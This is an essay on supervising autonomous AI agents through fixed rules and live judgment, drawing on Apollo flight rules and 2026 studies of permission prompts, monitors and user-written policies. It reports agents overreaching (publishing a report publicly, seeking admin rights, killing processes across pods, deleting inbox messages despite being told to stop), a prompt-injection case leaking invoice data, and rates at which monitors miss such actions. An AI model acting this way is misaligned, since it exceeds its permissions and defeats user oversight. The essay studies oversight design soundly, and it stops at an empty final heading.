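# Fixed rules and live judgment in the human supervision of autonomous AI agents

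## What flight rules are and what supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The people who supervise an agent can decide in advance what will happen if a particular thing goes wrong, or they can decide when it does. Similarly, they can settle a permission beforehand or have the agent stop and ask. NASA's flight controllers, the engineers who direct space missions from the ground, have used both methods since the early 1960s. They agreed on many decisions before launch and wrote them down as flight rules, which NASA called mission rules during the Apollo program. They made the other decisions at their consoles while the spacecraft flew.

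### How an agent works, and where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature to a program. The agent reads the relevant files, forms a plan, edits a file, runs the tests, looks at the result and adjusts the plan. It repeats this process until the tests pass or something stops it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, describes the loop as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. The model only produces text. Software around it, known as the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. Most of a supervisor's controls are in the harness, including limits on the number of steps, cost and running time. Without such limits, an agent can loop indefinitely.

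Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users intervene at most of the usual points, including some before the run. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes a planning mode in which the agent can explore but, in most sessions, cannot edit the source code until the user approves its plan. Users can also write standing permission rules that allow a type of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. A rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

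During a run, the agent's software may show a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action. In manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a monitor has made most of these decisions in new sessions on the main subscription plans since August 2026. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. This one checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or that overreach, meaning they go beyond the user's task. The agent usually then tries something else, and the user hears about the block only if the agent asks for approval or blocks accumulate. Other systems bring in a person as soon as the software detects a risk, such as an irreversible operation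 or low confidence.

The user can also stop the run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* includes a diagram of the agent's loop in which the user can interrupt at any point. After the agent finishes, a person can review the changed files or read the logs, which in most production systems record each model call and tool call.

A supervisor who steps in later knows more about what the agent has done but has less control over the outcome. Before the run, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the supervisor has to guess what the agent will come across. At review, the supervisor can see everything the agent did but may be too late to do much about it. For example, a developer can restore an edited file but cannot recall a customer list that the agent has posted publicly.

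### What a flight rule is

Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, gives the fullest short account of the Apollo rules. Larry Keyser worked on them in Houston, and the Apollo 11 rule book lists him as a contact for comments and questions. He defines mission rules as agreements on what to do when a flight departs from normal, made by NASA's managers, the astronauts, the flight operations staff, the program offices and the contractors who built the vehicles. Kranz and Covington, in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*, call the rules a "three-way agreement" among controllers, crew and management. In both accounts, the groups settled in advance what they might otherwise have argued about during the flight.

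NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight set the policy for writing and reviewing flight rules. The Director of Flight Operations and the Flight Director, who leads the control team during a mission, supplied guidelines for each flight. Individual controllers then wrote the rules for failures in the systems they watched. Crew safety took priority over everything else. Keyser lists ten areas that the rules covered, including the performance limits of the spacecraft, the criteria for aborting, medical matters, moonwalks, ground equipment, recovery at sea and the launch window.

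The rules also settled who could act. Keyser warns that failing to act promptly because nobody knew whose job it was "can be just as disastrous as the wrong action." NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) gives the rules' purpose as minimizing "the amount of real-time rationalization required" when something unexpected happens. Each specific rule in that book has columns for the failure, the phase of flight, the ruling, and notes and cues.

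The book grew with experience. Time's *Conductor in a Command Post*, a profile of the flight director Christopher Kraft, reports that Kraft had been compiling the rules since the flights of the Mercury program began in 1959. Kraft recalled of the first launches that "we didn't know how to fly and we didn't know enough rules." By the end of Mercury, *Mission Control for Manned Space Flight* (Kraft, Hodge and Kranz, 1963) described the rules as covering most of the contingencies that might occur in a mission. The book had reached 300 pages and 882 entries by the time of the Time profile, which dates from the Gemini flights that followed, after nine crewed missions. The Apollo 11 edition has 31 numbered sections.

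Keyser says that before launch NASA had analyzed about 80 percent of the problems, large and small, that came up in flight during Apollo, and had documented a course of action for them. Kranz and Covington give the same figure and say that controllers had also simulated those problems.

The 80 percent figure is NASA's own retrospective count, and neither account lists the problems or explains how anyone counted them. Trivial faults apparently count the same as grave ones. Kranz and Covington's chapter appears in NASA's *What Made Apollo a Success?* (1971), which reprints articles from a March 1970 magazine issue. If the figure was in the original article, it predates Apollo 13, whose oxygen tank exploded that April, and the four landings after it. Yet in 1974 Keyser gives the same 80 percent for the whole program, and likewise says that controllers readily solved the other 20 percent. Keyser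 may have counted again, but seems more likely to have repeated the earlier estimate.

The percentage also can't be compared with anything, since NASA flew no Apollo missions without rules. It is some evidence that engineers who know a machine well can foresee most of its problems, but it doesn't show whether the written responses were better than what the same controllers would have worked out on the spot. Keyser gives a separate reason to think they were better, which is that controllers who invent a response in flight have little or no time to review, simulate and rewrite it.

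### Fixed rules, live judgment and mixtures of the two

A fixed rule is a decision made in advance about what to do if a specified condition occurs. One of the Apollo 11 rules that Keyser reproduces covers the loss of telemetry, the measurements radioed to the ground, during the lunar module's powered descent to the Moon. The crew were to abort if the loss came before they took over manual flying, at about 500 feet, and to continue if it came later. A standing instruction that a coding agent must never run a certain command is also a fixed rule.

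Live judgment is a decision a person makes during the event, using the evidence available at the time. Kraft and colleagues print a transcript of one such decision from the Mercury-Atlas 5 flight. Controllers in Hawaii had noticed the spacecraft's thrusters firing too much, and at that rate the fuel would probably have run out before the end of the third orbit. The tracking station in California confirmed the activity 12 seconds before the moment to fire the braking rockets, and the control center at Cape Canaveral decided within those seconds to bring the spacecraft down. A developer who reads an unfamiliar command at a permission prompt and chooses whether to allow it is also judging live, usually with less at stake and no team to consult.

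Every fixed rule needs a trigger, the observable condition that brings it into force. One abort limit for the Apollo 11 crew early in the launch was a pitch or yaw rate of 4 degrees per second. Claude Code counts blocked actions and returns control to manual approval after three in a row or twenty in a session.

A default action is what happens when nobody decides in time. Before the Apollo 11 launch, the Flight Director was supposed to tell the launch team whether the wind might carry an escaping capsule onto land instead of water. If the team received no evaluation, it had to assume a land landing and apply the wind limits for one. Claude Code has a similarly cautious default. It refuses an action if the server that should review the action returns no verdict.

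A commit point is a moment after which turning back is harder, so it requires a go/no-go decision beforehand. For the first five minutes of the powered descent, the lunar module could return to orbit on its descent engine alone, and an abort was the preferred response to a system failure under Apollo's guidelines. After that, too little descent propellant remained, and for most failures it was safer to land and take off again about two hours later. Before a commit point, the Flight Director would poll the specialists, who each declared their system "go" or "no-go". For a coding agent, a command that discards unsaved changes to a program is a small-scale commit point, and Claude Code's monitor checks what the command would discard before allowing it.

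Most practice mixes rules with judgment, because a rule can fix the action, the deadline, or only who decides. The telemetry rule fixes the action. An Apollo 11 countdown rule put a time limit on checking. Controllers who saw an essential item fail had to confirm the failure before asking for a halt, except in the last minute before liftoff, when they were to ask without confirming. Other rules specify only who decides. The Flight Director could take "any necessary action" to complete the mission, and if the radio link failed, the command pilot took charge, though still within the rules. Claude Code handing control back after repeated blocks also settles only who decides next.

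Apollo's planners sometimes left room for judgment on purpose. The NASA history *Chariots for Apollo* records that nobody wanted landing rules so narrow that the crew could not land. If pilots did not see the exact landmarks, the planners let them give up the landing, try again on another orbit, or continue the descent.

### Where the comparison with spaceflight breaks down

Kranz and Covington thought their methods would suit any field "where one can visualize malfunctions, document solutions, and rehearse the resulting actions," but AI agents fit that description imperfectly.

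The deepest difference is that an agent pursues goals and a spacecraft does not. Apollo's rule writers did not have to consider how a failing fuel cell would respond to a rule, but an agent may respond to a blocked path by finding another. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent sought a role with full administrative control. The monitor stopped both. OpenAI's agents went much further in 2026, when they broke into outside systems. A rule that names only the expected route to a harm can therefore miss the route an agent finds instead, so rules for agents probably work better if they name the harm itself.

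Supervising agents also differs from supervising Mercury flights in staffing and speed. Mercury had 16 flight controllers in its control center and 42 more at tracking stations for one spacecraft, while one developer may oversee several agents. Anthropic estimates that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. A single action can also affect a large system, as when one of the company's agents tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. For Mercury's controllers, "real time" meant anything from a few seconds to about an hour, depending on the phase of the flight, but an agent can finish a destructive command before a person has read it.

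Agents are easier to supervise in one respect, though, because they can usually wait for a person to respond, while a lander descending to the Moon cannot hover indefinitely as controllers think. Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage and makes it feasible to roll back mistakes. Refusing by default therefore often does little harm when supervising an agent, whereas halting a spacecraft in the middle of a maneuver could kill the crew. Some tasks, however, do harm if the agent abandons them halfway.

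Finally, supervisors of AI agents know less about the systems they oversee than Apollo's controllers did. The controllers drew schematics of every spacecraft system, and their detailed rules covered single failures of each one, down to the individual measurements that a decision would need. Nobody has a comparable schematic of an AI model, whose behavior can shift with the wording of a task or with a new version. Supervisors can use logs of what agents do to build a catalogue of failures, and Zhou and colleagues describe developers using such records to diagnose problems after an incident. But the people who supervise agents today are probably closer to Kraft's position in 1959 than to the Apollo 11 team's, and they have little reason to expect a first set of rules to cover close to 80 percent of what goes wrong.

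## How well people judge agent actions as they happen

Supervisors who lack rules for most of what an agent might do have to rely on live judgment. With coding agents, this has mainly meant answering permission prompts, and in 2026 several research groups measured how well people answer them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest test, published in August 2026, to find out whether its monitor was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester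 approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands the monitor allowed, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. Six is a small number, but in this test a person reviewing the commands the monitor allowed would have added very little protection.

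People also did worse later in sessions. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it set the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. The 17 percent is arguably more worrying, because the early testers had little reason to be tired and still approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

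The true figure for people at work could well be higher. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could break. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and gains if customers let agents run for longer. Its account doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers or the monitor stopped harmless ones during the study. Without those false-alarm rates, the catch rates are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had measured the monitor's false alarms separately, and reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents.

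The March article also includes a test on 52 real cases of overreach, of which the monitor missed 17 percent. Anthropic collected these cases partly from sessions in which an employee refused the action, so attentive people evidently catch some of them. The company wrote then that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the monitor is "arguably a regression." In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is slightly at odds with the experiment, unless people reviewing such changes are far more careful than the testers were. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it.

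Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under the monitor. Customers could choose which mode to use, so this was not an experiment, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions and can't be turned into rates for all sessions.

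### Why people approve almost everything

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, it reported 97 percent. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish a careless reviewer from a careful one who has nothing to object to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how rarely there is reason to object. It describes a monitor that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a user. The monitor approved 713 of those 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent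 found a safer path in 4 cases and stopped to ask in 3.

If about 1 percent of Claude Code's prompts are also dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them, which is more than users do. Out of 1,000 prompts, 10 would be dangerous. Users would refuse about 30, but at the testers' catch rate, only one or two of those refusals would be of dangerous commands. The rest would be of commands that were harmless or that the user disliked for some other reason. This estimate is rough, because the two products prompt for different things and OpenAI's monitor makes mistakes. Still, reviewers who catch most dangerous commands and reviewers who miss most of them could both approve about 97 percent of prompts, so telling them apart requires testing them with planted dangerous commands.

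Dangerous actions may be harder to notice when they are rare. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught 45 percent of the unsafe actions, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they also had few decisions to make, on tasks such as email and procurement, so the difference can't be entirely due to how common the unsafe actions were.

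Hossain and colleagues mainly varied the content of the prompt. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

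Showing the exact details of the action lowered approvals of unsafe proposals from 55 to 43.3 percent. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events lowered them to 32.5 percent. When the interface also connected those events and stated the action's combined effect, the figure was 24.2 percent, although this last difference could be chance (after adjustment, it was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more). The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the fullest one, and approvals of legitimate actions fell from 91.7 to 85.8 percent.

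Approval prompts for coding agents often give even an attentive reviewer too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

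### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who answer many prompts to stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers is the most direct measurement of it, and developers also describe it in their own work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the point of working faster. Another stopped reading altogether with three hours left to deliver.

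Salerno and colleagues point out that the real decline in care is probably larger than reported, since respondents were describing their own behavior. Nearly half (47.7 percent) believed that they read requests carefully, and 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet Anthropic's testers mostly failed to stop commands that should have prompted that closer look. The two groups are different people, but the survey answers are still not a safe measure of how many dangerous commands developers catch.

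Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had enabled a mode that allows every action without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that Codex users frustrated by the default mode switch to one that enforces no limits. A strict prompting policy can therefore leave users less protected than a looser one they would tolerate.

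Salerno and colleagues argue that software that learns from past decisions shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence that the user wants the same action approved in future, because those approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals or got around them.

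Better prompts would not remove the shortage of attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their work week.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. According to a Blockchain News summary of figures Anthropic published in February 2026 on Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

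They may have stopped checking each action and started watching the work as a whole, stepping in when it went wrong. Many developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues described doing this. About 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, although 40 percent said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring.

The evidence for a change in skill is weak, though. A rise from 5 to 9 percent is modest, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* states in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." Some of the rise may also come from the settings. Users in manual mode can object by refusing a prompt, but users with automatic approval can object during a run only by interrupting, so the same number of objections would produce more interruptions. Manual approval was the default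 at the time, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the shift toward automatic approval may be users adjusting the product to suit them.

Users may also interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when it is fixing the wrong bug. No one has measured how many dangerous actions experienced users stop by interrupting, and they can stop one only if they notice it before the agent finishes.

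### Asking fewer and larger questions

Users seem far more willing to object when Claude Code shows them a plan. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people should be asked fewer, larger questions, since they appear to engage with those.

That may be right, but the gap has simpler explanations. A plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes any one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions and the user has the same 3 percent chance of objecting to each as to a single action, they would reject about 39 percent of plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39) without examining any part more closely. Users also care more about the contents of a plan. Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.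 The 39 percent includes cases where developers reject a plan because they want a different feature, which doesn't catch anything dangerous.

Plans also leave out whatever the agent improvises later. The agent at Anthropic that tried to publish a report on a public site did so only after an internal upload failed, which a reviewer reading its plan beforehand could hardly have predicted.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a randomized trial in October 2026, gives some idea of how people handle larger questions. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. They estimated the benefits of an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it. They faced choices with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, the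 researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would favor and didn't tell the analysts. The agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts went with the agent's assigned preference 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in their reasons, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), which also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Turner reports in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that about half of the analysts surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

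Both answers were defensible, so the analysts were not wrong to follow the agent, and they might have resisted a plainly bad suggestion. But these were expert questions that a supervisor would want people to decide, and the analysts' answers mostly matched a coin toss made before the session. Having people decide larger questions instead will reduce the number of prompts. Whether they would catch more of what matters is unknown, because neither the plan-rejection figures nor this trial involved a dangerous step planted in a plan for reviewers to find.

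### Rules that people write for themselves

Instead of answering prompts, people can decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on people who don't work in software. Yan recruited them online and kept 113 after exclusions. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

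Some participants allowed or denied each of the 18 actions themselves. Others had a model that let 8 actions through and sent them the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. The rest set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Yan's unadjusted results follow.

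| | Approval of each action | Model review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that the user approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Mean time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Yan included the time spent writing rules, using them did not reliably save time compared with approving each action.

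The 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to decide when the agent proposed an action. Together they faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 prompted them to decide. They approved 133 of those, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had the user's explicit approval at the time. These results therefore don't show that fixed rules protect people less than live judgment does.

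Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who picks "ask" for private information prefers that the assistant check first but hasn't committed to an answer, so they decide based on how they feel when the prompt appears. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar actions, including whether an assistant should read their private messages unasked. Participants who had answered "never" to such a question later received 56 prompts for the matching action, because their rule for that category was "ask." They approved 24 of them.

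Some of the reluctance to commit was sensible, because the categories were broad. A person might well want the assistant to pay for the airport ride but not the lounge pass. When participants had answered the two questions about a category differently, they usually chose "ask" (53 of 66 times). But when they had answered "never" to both or "allow" to both, they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

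It is less clear why the rule writers approved so many of the prompts they saw. People who felt strongly may have chosen "never" and so received no prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when the total includes actions the rules blocked, about 60 percent of overreach actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved each action. Perhaps people feel that a prompt triggered by their own rule has already passed a check. Yan's design can't establish the reason, and the comparison of approval rates was exploratory.

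The study has other weaknesses. It was a simulation of about 11 minutes with no real money or messages at risk. Yan first assigned people to the three arrangements at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone, which could have brought in a different sort of participant. The result also appeared among the 94 people in the original randomized sample, where the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved each action. But only 16 of the 94 had written rules, and the interval ran from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

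A more basic problem is that Yan counts every unrequested action as overreach, even if the user welcomed it. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88 percent of the people asked to approve each action allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. When Yan compared outcomes with what participants had said beforehand that they wanted, the rules group did about as well as the model-review group. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people approved actions outside the task than that they were harmed by doing so.

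The participants who approved each action also did much better than Anthropic's testers. They blocked about 60 percent of overreach, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The participants were not software experts, but they read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages" instead of shell commands. They answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those were for overreach. Live judgment seems to work tolerably under these conditions, but they don't apply to a developer who gets a hundred technical prompts a day.

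The rules that did commit their authors were too few for a proper test. The 16 "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also stopped 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

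## Choosing which oversight decisions to fix in advance

A team that supervises agents can't write a rule for every situation, and the results on permission prompts suggest that it shouldn't leave everything to live judgment either. It therefore has to choose which decisions to fix in advance. For each decision, it can first ask whether a person could decide in time. If so, it can compare the drawbacks of deciding live with those of a rule.

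### Whether a person can decide in time

To decide live, a person has to notice an alert, understand the situation and act. Live judgment is available only if they can finish before the harm becomes irreversible:

t<sub>notice</sub> + t<sub>understand</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> < t<sub>harm</sub>

Here t<sub>harm</sub> is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point when the damage becomes irreversible. The other terms are the times the person needs for each step. If the left side is larger, someone has to decide the response in advance, and software usually has to carry it out.

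Experiments give a rough lower limit on how long a person takes to respond. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 to 33 seconds per prompt, depending on how much the prompt showed, and Yan's rule writers took about 9 seconds. These people were already looking at the screen, whereas a developer who leaves an agent running over lunch might take an hour to respond. A command that deletes a folder can finish in under a second.

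Permission prompts avoid this problem by making the agent wait until someone answers. But the waiting is itself a fixed rule, and it is reliable only if software enforces it. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting." This instruction was only text that the agent could fail to follow, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation. It did not stop when she told it to.

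*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to long, open-ended tasks. It recommends automatic safeguards for consequences that come too fast for a person to respond to, and checks before serious irreversible actions. It adds that people who handle exceptions need enough time to respond and the authority to abort.

Extra time doesn't always help, though. Li and colleagues point out that if two runs of an agent leave identical records but only one has departed from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and so will be wrong about one. The same is true of a person who sees only the record. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job," and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer who saw only the command could not tell whether the job belonged to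 the user or a colleague. A rule requiring the agent to look up the job's owner first would help more than a slower, more careful review.

Rules aren't always feasible either, because each one needs an observable trigger. "Stop if the agent has misunderstood the user" doesn't have one. When a person would be too slow and nobody can write a workable trigger, the supervisor can still decide whether to give the agent access at all. The software developer Willison (2026) came to this view while considering a malicious software package that an agent might install as an ordinary step in running tests. Willison could not see how any version of Anthropic's monitor would protect against it, and proposed instead running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

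### What a rule costs and what live judgment costs

A rule takes work to draft and test. After that, its costs come from its mistakes, which are stopping harmless actions (false stops) and letting dangerous ones through (misses). Live judgment needs no drafting, but each decision takes attention and may delay the work, and people also make both kinds of mistake. The expected costs are:

Rule: C<sub>R</sub> = K + N(1 − p)s<sub>R</sub>F + Np·m<sub>R</sub>H

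Live judgment: C<sub>L</sub> = N(a + d) + N(1 − p)s<sub>L</sub>F + Np·m<sub>L</sub>H

The example below measures every cost in minutes of someone's working time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Actions the agent proposes | 10,000 |
| p | Share of actions that are dangerous | 0.001 (10 actions) |
| K | Cost of drafting and testing the rule | 2,400 (one working week, assumed) |
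| F | Cost of one false stop | 2 (assumed) |
| H | Cost of one miss | 600 (assumed) |
| a | Attention per live decision | 0.15 (9 seconds) |
| d | Delay per live decision | 0 (assumed) |
| s<sub>R</sub>, s<sub>L</sub> | Share of harmless actions that the rule or the person stops | 0.004, 0.03 |
| m<sub>R</sub>, m<sub>L</sub> | Share of dangerous actions that the rule or the person misses | 0.11, 0.864 |

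The example's ten dangerous actions in 10,000 is close to the seven that OpenAI's monitor refused in its illustrative snapshot. The miss rates come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. Nobody has tried a plain written rule on the same commands, so the example treats Anthropic's monitor as the rule. This is a simplification because a model interprets the blocking criteria, although Anthropic wrote them in advance.

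The example takes the monitor's false-stop rate from Anthropic's measurements on its employees' actions. For people, it uses the 3 percent of prompts that Claude Code users refuse, because nearly all the refused actions must be harmless if dangerous ones are this rare. Yan's participants who had to approve each action refused more, about 6 percent of the actions their tasks required.

With these values, the rule stops about 40 harmless actions and misses 1.1 dangerous ones, for a total of 2,400 + 80 + 660 = 3,140 minutes. Live judgment takes about 7,280 minutes: 1,500 for attention, 600 for about 300 false stops, and 5,184 for 8.64 misses. The rule takes less than half as much time, even though the example doesn't count delay.

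Changing the inputs can reverse this result. The "careful reviewer" in the next table catches 95 percent of dangerous actions and spends 33 seconds on each decision. The time comes from Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt, but the catch rate is hypothetical.

| Change to the example | Rule | Live judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,140 | 7,280 |
| 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous | 2,470 | 730 |
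| Careful reviewer | 3,140 | 6,400 |
| Careful reviewer, and a miss costs 10,000 minutes | 13,480 | 11,100 |
| Careful reviewer, and only 720 actions need a decision, including all 10 dangerous ones | 3,070 | 740 |
| Ambiguous requests, where the rule misses 81 percent and stops 9.2 percent of harmless actions | 9,100 | 7,280 |

The number of actions matters because drafting the rule costs money up front. At the original rates, the rule recovers that cost after about 3,700 actions. But a developer whose agent comes with a monitor pays almost nothing for drafting, so the rule is cheaper from the start.

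Careful review of all 10,000 actions takes 5,500 minutes, so it is worthwhile here only when missing a dangerous command does as much harm as losing about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of work. This gives some support to Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes production changes themselves, but only if they catch about seven times as large a share of dangerous commands as the testers did.

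Live judgment does much better when people review fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that limits what they see. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Designers sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's decision, and a careful reviewer could make those decisions in under seven hours. But most of live judgment's advantage in the table comes from the time needed to draft the rule. Without drafting, the totals would be about 670 minutes for the rule and 740 for the reviewer.

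Ambiguous requests are the worst case for the monitor. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks where the user's authorization was deliberately unclear. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. It also stopped 9.2 percent of harmless actions on low-risk tasks and 34.8 percent on high-risk ones. The table leaves the human rates unchanged because nobody has measured people on the same tasks. People might do worse than the testers, who faced clearly dangerous commands, or much better, because a user knows what they meant.

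How cautious a rule should be depends partly on how much harm a false stop does. Anthropic's monitor begins with a fast filter, which on its own stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of overreach. A slower stage then reviews whatever the filter flags, which lowers false stops to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the slower stage avoids about 809 false stops and adds about one miss, so it is worth having unless a miss does more harm than about 780 false stops. A false stop usually just makes the agent retry once, so a serious miss could easily do more harm than that, and a team that protects a production database might reasonably prefer the filter alone.

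Having a person check everything the monitor allows would not be worth the time either. A second look at all 10,000 actions would take another 1,500 minutes and, if people caught as few of the monitor's misses as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent about 34 minutes' worth of harm.

These are averages, which are a poor guide when a single miss could be ruinous. As Willison notes, the monitor still failed to stop 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If one of those commands could destroy a company's only copy of its data, the company should remove the agent's access or make a backup, regardless of the formula's result.

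### How often the decision comes up

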